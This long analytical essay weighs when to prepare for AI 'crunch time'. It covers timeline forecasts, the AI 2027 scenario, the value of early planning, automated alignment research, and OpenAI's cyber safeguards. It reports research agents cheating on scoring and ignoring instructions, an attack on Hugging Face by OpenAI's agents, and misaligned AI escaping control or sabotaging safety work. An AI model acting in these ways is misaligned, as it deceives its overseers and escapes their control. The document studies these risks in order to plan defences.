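In the worked example, the 100-hour plan was a better use of time than research only if the chance of the kind of crunch the researcher planned for was above 33%. To estimate that chance, she has to guess whether the crunch will come while her plan is still good, so she needs some idea of when it will come. The best-known forecasts estimate when AI will reach some stated level of capability, but the rushed decisions of crunch time could come before or after that.

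### What the forecasts are dates of

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

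Three months earlier the group disagreed much more. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an easier milestone would arrive. This was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027, Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

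The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their model's most aggressive forecast.

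Outsiders can't check most of the evidence about how soon crunch time may come. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and AI may improve faster on those than in ordinary work.

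Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. He compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that between June and October 2026 the length of task that AI could reliably do inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. METR and Naam could both be right if Anthropic is moving faster than its rivals, or if test scores overstate what AI can do in messy work.

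Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, gives a much wider range for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

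| Forecast | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
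| Zvi, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years | None stated |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, since a company could have an automated coder years before any AI could take over the world. But Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same definition in August and still differed by more than two years. Ord also wrote eight months before the METR report and may have shortened his estimate since.

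A forecast that assumes nobody slows down is a poor guide to the date for someone who expects her planned slowdown to work. She should treat it as the deadline for having her plan ready. If the November forecast is right, companies and governments have about a year to decide whether to let anyone build such a system, so the crunch may have started already.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since compared it with events. This is one of the few tests of whether a detailed scenario helps people foresee anything. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that specific claims let people think a situation through but are less likely to be true than vague ones. If a scenario makes ten independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 11%. The project therefore looked mainly at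 how fast events were moving along the predicted path.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that progress was about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario by the end of September 2025, though it tested only the predictions that were easiest to verify. A later assessment by the group that wrote the scenario, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), found slower progress, with events moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

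By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implies that the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, while 60% would imply early 2028. The graders had dropped some older predictions about test scores and computing power, which may explain part of the rise from 65%.

A single figure for pace hides large differences between measures. A critic of the first grading pointed out that AI was speeding up software research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point. He thought the 65% figure mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction. The group says the research speed-up looks so far behind partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, it concluded from METR's report that the speed-up due to AI was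 five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is the measure closest to the group's main concern, and it went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, which suggests that nobody measures it well.

The scenario's content also had a mixed record. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* rates the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, as very accurate. According to the update, *AI 2027* was also about right to put Chinese models six months behind the best American ones. But the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted that it would, and American companies had not made themselves secure against their own AI agents.

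The group's biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, which was much lower in the chosen survey than the scenario had predicted. One reader thought the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face confirmed this, because most people never heard of it or dismissed it as hype. Lifland's group is considering leaving public attention out of its estimate of pace, on the grounds that AI doesn't advance faster when people notice it. That is reasonable for a forecast, but a planner who was counting on public pressure to force a pause would have made a serious mistake.

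*AI 2027* was a useful guide to what AI systems would be able to do, at least for its first 16 months, but a less useful guide to how governments, companies and the public would respond. The AI Futures Project did most of the grading of its own scenario, and the most dramatic predictions are for dates still to come.

### When the pace is wrong

Suppose a company's scenario puts a dangerous event 24 months away. The company writes a playbook, which loses half its value each year, as in the worked example, and starts a 24-month security upgrade.

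| What happens | Months until the event | Value the playbook keeps | Is the upgrade finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event comes five months early | 19 | 33% | No |
| The event comes on time | 24 | 25% | Just |
| Events move at 75% of the expected pace | 32 | 16% | Yes |
| Events move at 65% of the expected pace | 37 | 12% | Yes |

If the event comes late, the company's playbook will be out of date, but the company will have extra months to revise it. If the event comes early, the company may not be able to finish the upgrade in time. It should therefore start slow projects early and settle the details of its playbook later.

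Forecasts are not precise enough for planning by date. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. If a company had timed its plans by his forecast at the start of the year, those plans would have been about two years too late by August.

A company can reduce this problem by tying its plan to an event, such as a model passing a certain test, instead of a date, but the test must still work when the time comes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how hard this can be. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete, half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and her forecast seemed much too low.

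METR's test also had few tasks hard enough for that model, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a company had promised to tighten its security once a model reached 20 hours, its staff could not have known whether this model had. They would have needed a second test, or a rule for what to do when the first became uninformative.

### Why an unlikely early crunch can deserve more work

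A planner who thinks the crunch will probably come late may still do more good by planning for an early one. Cotton-Barratt's argument for this assumes the same diminishing returns as the worked example, where each doubling of total effort helps about equally. One more person-year of work then helps about ten times as much when the total is 1,000 person-years as when it is 10,000.

In its simplest form, the argument gives

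value of an extra hour = chance of the scenario ÷ total effort by the time it arrives.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an early crunch, before which people will have done 1,000 person-years of work, and a 50% chance of a late one, before which they will have done 10,000. Dividing 10% by 1,000 gives twice as much as dividing 50% by 10,000, so an extra hour aimed at the early crunch is worth twice as much, even though that crunch is one-fifth as likely. The totals have to include work people will do between now and the crunch, because the value of an extra hour depends on how much they will have done by the time they need the answer.

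The formula in Cotton-Barratt's paper also multiplies the chance by the relevance of work done now, to allow for nearsightedness. In 2015, his colleagues' middle estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the five decades after that. Work on the earlier problem was 1.5 times as relevant, and the later problem would receive 10 times as much effort in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, hence his result of about three to one in favour of early scenarios.

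His second version reverses the result because it assumes that work done today makes the field grow. If an extra hour makes total effort 1% larger from then on, the benefit is the same however late the crunch comes. The formula then depends on past effort but not future effort. If people have so far done equal amounts of work on the early and late crunches in the example, an extra hour aimed at the late one is worth five times as much, because the late one is five times as likely.

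A playbook for next year rarely brings anyone into the field, so the first version probably suits the playbook better, while the second suits field-building. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore supports planning for an early crunch much more than recruiting people for one.

He acknowledges that the argument also depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If the chance of success rose with the square root of total effort, an extra hour aimed at the late crunch in the example would be worth 1.6 times as much as one aimed at the early crunch. Nobody has measured how fast returns diminish in AI safety.

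His boundary of 20 years is too coarse for present decisions, but the method still works with closer dates. If the field's total effort keeps growing at 21% a year, McAleese's rate for technical workers, the total work done by 2035 will be about 4.6 times the total by 2027. Planning for a crunch in 2027 would then be as valuable as planning for one in 2035 even if the early crunch were only 22% as likely. This argument is more useful to people who share Ord's doubts than to those who accept the AI Futures Project's forecast, who already think 2027 is likely.

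### Is success worth more at some dates than others?

Cotton-Barratt assumed that preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever it would happen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, questions this. It compares how much good a person can do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is.

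People who favour working on short timelines point out that if the automation comes soon, fewer others will have worked on the problem and the risk of AI taking over will be higher. Forethought accepts both points but adds that a future without an AI takeover could still go badly, for example because a handful of people seize power. Two of its researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them. A future without a takeover is 29% more valuable by one researcher's estimates, and 54% by the other's, if the automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027. Leaving aside which date is likelier, someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in that case than in the 2035 one.

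This weakens the case for early scenarios but doesn't necessarily overturn it. In the example with 10% and 50%, the early crunch would still be ahead, by 1.6 or 1.3 to one instead of two to one. The researchers also have little confidence in their numbers, and say that on a different day they might have concluded that the future is most valuable if timelines are short.

The note gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably plan for short timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should probably plan for a date nearer to 2035, since it takes time to spend large sums well. Those who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively plan for about 2045.

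The note says that detailed plans for reducing risk with "shovel-ready techniques", meaning ones people could use today, look most valuable if AI comes soon. Today's leading companies will probably still lead in 2027, but by 2045 China and the United States may be equally likely to lead. Slower progress would also probably give institutions more warning, and so more time to write a better plan than anyone could today.

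### Planning without a date

Ord argues that everyone should spread their expectations for when transformative AI will arrive over a wide range of years, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very uncertain themselves. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that it would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. On that forecast, a plan designed only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being designed for the wrong period.

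Officials who hear that experts are uncertain may assume whichever date suits them, or wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Ord expects that to happen only when events are under way and there is time for little more than knee-jerk responses. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge by working on early-arrival scenarios somewhat more than their probability alone would justify. Cotton-Barratt's formula is one way to decide how much more.

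Ord suspects that people who already work on AI safety are betting that transformative AI will come early, not just hedging against it. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks slow projects, such as founding an organisation or a research field, can still be the best choice. They look much worse if Lifland and his colleagues are right that a five-year project started now has a 35 to 65% chance of being overtaken in its first 14 months or so.

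These views lead to different decisions about the researcher's plan. Assume, generously, that she can keep it up to date with no extra work, and that the kind of crunch she planned for comes whenever the forecast AI does. With a 65% chance, the 100-hour plan is worth 260 present hours and the research 165. With a 35% chance, they are almost equal, at 140 and 135. With Ord's one in five, the plan is worth 80 and the research 120. But in all three cases, the first 10 hours of planning are worth at least 3.2 present hours each, while an hour of research is never worth more than 1.65. The disagreement about timelines therefore matters mainly for whether to make the long plan, and hardly affects the case for the short one.

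Mowshowitz thinks a plan made now is bad if it needs more time than a crunch in 2027 would leave, or if it fails when the crunch comes later. A company that moved all its researchers onto emergency work until the end of 2027 would fail the second test unless it had decided what they would do in 2028.

### Which plans last

How much the date of the crunch matters depends on a plan's shelf life, or how long it stays useful. The table uses invented rates of decay to show how much of its value, on average, each kind of preparation would still have when the crunch comes. It compares two hypothetical planners. The first expects the crunch soon, with a 60% chance that it comes in one year, 30% in nine years and 10% in 19 years. The second gives those dates 20%, 40% and 40%.

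| Preparation | Crunch probably soon | Date wide open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that loses half its value each year | 30% | 10% |
| Plan that loses a tenth of its value each year | 67% | 39% |
| Project that takes five years and then keeps its value | 40% | 80% |

Nearly all the value of the first plan comes from the chance that the crunch arrives within a year. If it comes in nine years, the plan will be almost worthless, but somebody can write a new one before then. A planner should therefore plan for a crunch that comes soon and spend little time making the plans last.

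Instructions for a particular model go out of date fastest, because companies release new models every few months. Contact lists go out of date when the people on them change jobs. A strategy for persuading the current US administration is useful until January 2029 at most. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, and he advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on anything tailored to today's world.

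A playbook for responding to AI agents that escape their operators' control may stay useful for a few years, since it depends more on how companies deploy agents than on which model they use. It will need rewriting if agents start to do most of the monitoring. Draft treaties probably last about as long as the balance of power they are based on, and one that relies on an American lead could be useless by 2035.

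A rule about who can halt a deployment should last longer, though it could still fail after a merger or if a government takes over the project. Methods for checking whether another country is keeping an agreement may also last for many years, and so may the skills people gain from rehearsing a crisis.

A plan can go out of date at any time, so a fixed annual review may come too late. A company could instead review its plan whenever it trains a much stronger model, changes its leadership or loses a test that the plan relies on. This might take an hour in a quiet year. It would take longer in a year like 2026, when the forecasts moved three times, but an old plan is also most likely to mislead people in such a year.

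## What AI labour does to the value of hours spent now

A plan or an experiment can lose its value even if it stays up to date, because an AI system may soon be able to produce an equally good one in minutes. Anyone deciding how to spend 100 hours now therefore has to guess which tasks AI will do well by crunch time.

### Adding to AI's work or multiplying it

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two views of what human research is worth once AI does research too. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, shared between people and AI systems. AI will probably do far more of it, so human work done today adds little to the total. In the multiplicative model, AI systems achieve more when the people directing them understand the subject better.

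Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have done 1,000 researcher-years of alignment work by crunch time, and AI systems then do the equivalent of 100,000 in a single year. In the additive model, ten more researcher-years of human work now would save the AI systems 53 minutes. In the multiplicative model, if understanding grows in proportion to the work people have done, the same ten researcher-years make the AI systems 1% more productive. That adds 1,000 researcher-years, so each extra researcher-year of human work now is worth 100 instead of one.

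Understanding probably grows more slowly than that. If each doubling of human work makes AI only 20% more productive, each extra year is worth about 26.

One reader's experience fits the multiplicative model. He could get useful answers from a language model only on subjects he almost understood already, where he could recognise the convincing wrong answers that usually came first. He suspected that AI multiplies competence and that some people's competence is negative, so AI would help them go wrong faster.

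Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, give a more general reason to think that human judgement will limit what AI achieves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones with no clear test of success. Alignment researchers face many fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

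This supports the multiplicative model only up to a point. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that AI may eventually make arguments that no human can follow. If so, another year of study now won't help a researcher much in judging them, and it might be better to work on ways of checking research done by AI.

### The months when AI help may be worth most

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, discussed using AI for safety work in *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, an 80,000 Hours interview that Rob Wiblin conducted in October 2025 and that was released in February 2026. She imagined that AI had taken over almost all AI research at the leading company. Progress she would otherwise expect to take 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. For part of that time, AI would be very useful but not yet powerful enough to escape human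 control.

Cotra wants companies and governments to use this window to move as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it. AI systems could work on alignment, fix software flaws before attackers find them, or help rival countries negotiate. She doesn't think anyone should wait for the window if AI can already help, but she expects its help to be most valuable then, partly because so little time would be left. AI systems that are good at AI research could also improve AI's weaker skills, such as defending against pandemics.

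Cotra's plan needs the window to last at least about six months, and people to notice it. It fails if AI becomes superintelligent within days, or if the first AI researchers are good only at making better AI. She thinks the most likely reason for failure is that companies don't move enough AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. The leading companies all say they will use AI to make AI safe, but none has said how much of its AI labour it will use for this.

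If Cotra's fear is right, the comparison between the two models reverses. With 100 AI workers on safety for a year, ten more researcher-years of human work now add a tenth as much as all the AI labour. If the understanding built by that human work makes the AI workers 1% more productive, that adds only one researcher-year, so the work is worth more for its own results. Persuading the company to promise 1,000 AI workers instead of 100 would add 900 researcher-years if it kept the promise, so an hour spent on that could be worth far more than an hour of research.

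AI labour may soon make progress much faster. Zvi, in *AI #193*, quotes a warning that Anthropic added to the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026. The company said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### What automated researchers have managed

AI already does some alignment research well when a test can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed ways to retrain a small model. They trained it for about 30 minutes, received scores on three to five tests, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced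 all ten behaviours, even on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost $128, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the computing power for training. One researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

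In another test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This may not count against the multiplicative model, because both groups had read the same published research. In a single run without the survey of that research, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% with it. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents benefit from published human research even when they don't need a person to give them a starting idea.

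People also chose the tests, and the results may not apply to research without tests. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits that limit.

Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on the same Claude model, one agent for each paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, and rejected both.

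The agents did all the engineering, though nearly all of the team's colleagues had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their research judgement was poor. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and one agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two questions are a small sample, though, and the graders, who had already answered them in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers.

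In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

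Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI reached this conclusion using its own metrics. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. A day of agent work may achieve much less than a day of human work, so the 3.1 figure doesn't mean that research at OpenAI is now four times as fast.

Later reports suggest a similar division of labour. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes nearly 1,000 agents that produced 936 studies in the 12 weeks to 12 November. Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with papers by people, without knowing which were which. They scored the agents' papers higher for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00) and the human papers higher for novelty (7.45 to 7.05). AI judges may favour work by other AI systems, so the agents' lead in rigour is less convincing.

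*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of an industrial search problem, found that agents needed human "babysitting" and tended to make small improvements rather than change the overall design. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked people and agents to create new tests for AI, and found that people were still crucial, especially for coming up with ideas.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) offers a way to reconcile that last finding with the agents that gained nothing from human ideas. Cotton-Barratt separates experiments, which AI can increasingly design and run, from conceptual work on what researchers should aim for. He counts the design of tests as conceptual work, and says it is often the hardest part of current experimental research. In the Anthropic study, the tests had already been designed when the agents started.

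All this evidence could soon be out of date. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that by late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. These models may be better at open questions than the ones Kirgis and his colleagues tested.

### Drafting a plan and getting people to agree to it

An AI system can already draft a playbook in minutes, listing the likely incidents, writing instructions for each and adapting a published template to a company's structure. But like the agents' rejected papers, the draft may look complete and still reflect poor judgement about what matters. Writing a playbook is also a fuzzy task, because nobody can fully test the result before an emergency, so somebody who knows the company has to check the draft.

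AI can draft a crisis playbook and prepare the papers for meetings about it, but even a perfect draft needs people to agree to it. The board has to give someone the authority to shut down a model, the engineers have to trust that person to use it sensibly, and the finance department has to set aside money for whatever the playbook requires.

Many of these agreements also take longer than a crisis allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people and institutions fall behind as technology speeds up, because human thought and discussion can't speed up to match. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have led to a different and much riskier course. The paper concludes that people must start before advanced AI arrives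 if they are to agree on sharing power afterwards or reform slow institutions.

Cotra likewise advises people to prepare now whatever AI will be worst at doing during a crisis. However good the AI is, stockpiling protective equipment takes a long time, and she thinks getting politicians used to an idea such as a treaty to slow AI down takes years. She also points out that it is easier to train AI to write a convincing white paper than to run a year-long project, because a reader can judge the paper in minutes.

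Cotra's employer in October 2025 is an example of why budgets need early work. A junior employee would usually propose a grant, and two to four levels of staff would then have to agree. Nobody would want a junior employee to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on AI labour during crunch time, but Cotra didn't know what process should replace the usual one. A funder might also find that AI labour had become too expensive, or that the leading company was keeping its best model to itself. She suggests buying computer chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that the funder's money grows if computing power becomes more expensive, but someone has to approve that purchase before prices rise.

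These examples help answer the objection that AI makes planning pointless. Most of the effort in planning goes into getting people to agree to a plan and fund it, and AI does little to reduce that. But this also strengthens the case against spending human hours on documents, because if AI can produce the text in minutes, a researcher who spends a week writing it has mostly wasted the week.

In the example of the 100-hour plan, suppose 40 hours went on writing and 60 on meetings and rehearsals, and an AI draft cuts the writing to two hours of checking. Suppose also that 60 of the researcher's 100 research hours went on coding and running experiments, and AI cuts these to ten hours of supervision. The totals of 200 and 150 present hours come from the original example, but the savings are invented.

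| Work | Human hours | Total value | Value per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written by hand | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Plan drafted by AI | 62 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Research done by hand | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Research with AI running the experiments | 50 | 150 | 3.0 |

AI makes both uses of her time more productive, and planning remains only slightly more valuable. The table assumes that an AI-drafted plan is as good as one the staff write themselves, but people learn by writing. If that learning would have provided more than 38% of the plan's value, an hour spent on the AI-drafted plan is worth less than an hour spent on the staff-written one.

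The table also leaves out what AI could do later. If AI can easily repeat an experiment at crunch time, the result is valuable now mainly because it can change what people do before then. A playbook written by people has lost more of its value than the experiment, because AI can already write one today. Of the three, agreement on who may halt a deployment has lost the least value.

A company still shouldn't wait until the emergency to draft its response plan. Its best AI system may be the one that has escaped control, and Cotra warns that a misaligned AI would have reason to do any protective work badly, not just alignment research. If staff ask that system for a plan, they could get one that helps the AI. They can avoid this by having a weaker, better understood model write the draft now, and they also need a draft to discuss in the meetings.

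AI might eventually make it easier to reach agreement too. Cotra hopes it could find policies that many people would accept, or terms that suit both the United States and China. She still expects that officials from the two countries will have to meet and approve the deal themselves. Planners could use AI to shorten the search for terms, and start introducing the officials to each other now.

### Specifying research now for AI to run later

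Some people think researchers should treat experiments similarly, by deciding now what AI should investigate and leaving most of the work to later systems. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post recommended working now on problems that are hard for AI to speed up but could become easy to speed up after a few years of effort, and gave the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work as an example. The reader also recommended working on problems where AI will never help much, such as policy.

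Suppose an experiment takes 20 hours to specify and 80 to run. In 100 hours, a researcher can finish one experiment or specify five. If AI could run the five later and the results would be just as useful then, specifying five is the better use of her time as long as each has more than a 20% chance of being run in time. If a late result is worth half as much as one today, because it can no longer change what people work on in between, the chance has to be above 40%. That chance depends partly on whether anyone will give her enough computing power during crunch time, when companies will want it for their own research.

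The agents in the Anthropic study had what a good specification needs: a defined failure, several tests to improve on and a hidden test they could not train for. A new or rare failure may have no test, which would leave the agents with nothing to aim at. A researcher who builds such a test today helps every AI system that later works on the problem. She has to do part of the experiment herself, because she can't know whether the test measures the right thing until she tries it on a model.

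Some experiments should start now even if AI could run them. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so finding a remedy could take many long runs. More AI researchers can do these runs in parallel, but they can't shorten a five-day run to an hour, so Ord's serial-depth argument for starting early still applies. But a problem that needs three years of human work before AI can take it over is a poor choice if OpenAI meets its target of an automated researcher by March 2028.

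The specification also has to stop agents from cheating. In the Anthropic study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. The team had anticipated some other kinds of cheating, and its software scored only methods whose code had passed a review. The agents in the two rejected studies were given written instructions on how long to explore and how many pages to write, but ignored both. A researcher who leaves a specification for crunch time should therefore build its most important rules into the software that runs the experiment, and test them on today's agents while she still has time to fix them.

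## Whether plans made in advance change decisions

In the worked example, the 100-hour plan beat research only if there was more than a 7.5% chance that colleagues would use it. Until now that chance has been a guess. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to make several hard safety decisions. Both had already published policies on how they would make them, so outsiders can compare those policies with what the companies did.

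A policy changes a company's decision only if the company would otherwise have acted differently or more slowly, which nobody can observe directly. It is some evidence that the policy mattered if the company acted at the point the policy specified, but evidence that it mattered little if the company acted in much the same way where it had no policy.

### OpenAI's rule for critical cyber capabilities

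OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It defines a High and a Critical level for each of three areas, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI is then supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

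On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and would at first let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

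The framework probably shaped these decisions. OpenAI judged Astra by the definition it had written in 2025, and announced its response within a day of reaching a conclusion. Its staff did not have to begin, as the European officials did in their tabletop exercise, by arguing about what counted as critical. OpenAI had also listed restricting access to trusted users among the framework's safeguards.

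But OpenAI did not stop developing Astra. In mid-August many workloads were still paused, but some of the model's training and evaluation continued because it met the new requirements. OpenAI could say that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, and that the safeguards were in place by the time it did. The rule allows this because the halt ends when OpenAI specifies a suitable standard, and OpenAI decides whether the standard is suitable.

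The framework's effect is also hard to separate from that of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out a few weeks earlier. The company was already tightening security and might have restricted Astra without any threshold. An earlier case is easier to interpret because OpenAI mentioned no incident that forced it to act. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, the company set out stronger safeguards and more testing. But this account is OpenAI's own, and the company had an interest in showing that its framework worked.

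OpenAI also failed to finish part of the plan in time. In 2025 it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was still rewriting it, when Astra may already have reached that level. OpenAI had left the details until it could see the danger more clearly, as sceptics of early planning recommend.

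### Pauses that no threshold triggered

OpenAI acted just as firmly without such a threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

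OpenAI said it needed the two-week pause to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It did not cite a rule specifying when to pause or for how long. If a company will pause without a written trigger, the restrictions on Astra are weaker evidence that written triggers matter.

OpenAI had written about this danger more than a year before the attack. In the 2025 framework, it noted that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Yet before the attack, OpenAI still did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest.

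OpenAI spent the weeks after the attack defining new security requirements, then moving its research onto systems that met them. It could have written the requirements before July, which might have saved some time, but the move would still have taken engineers many weeks.

The company then turned what it had learned into rules. Staff are expected to pause an activity if monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a "control room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework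 to turn this into policy.

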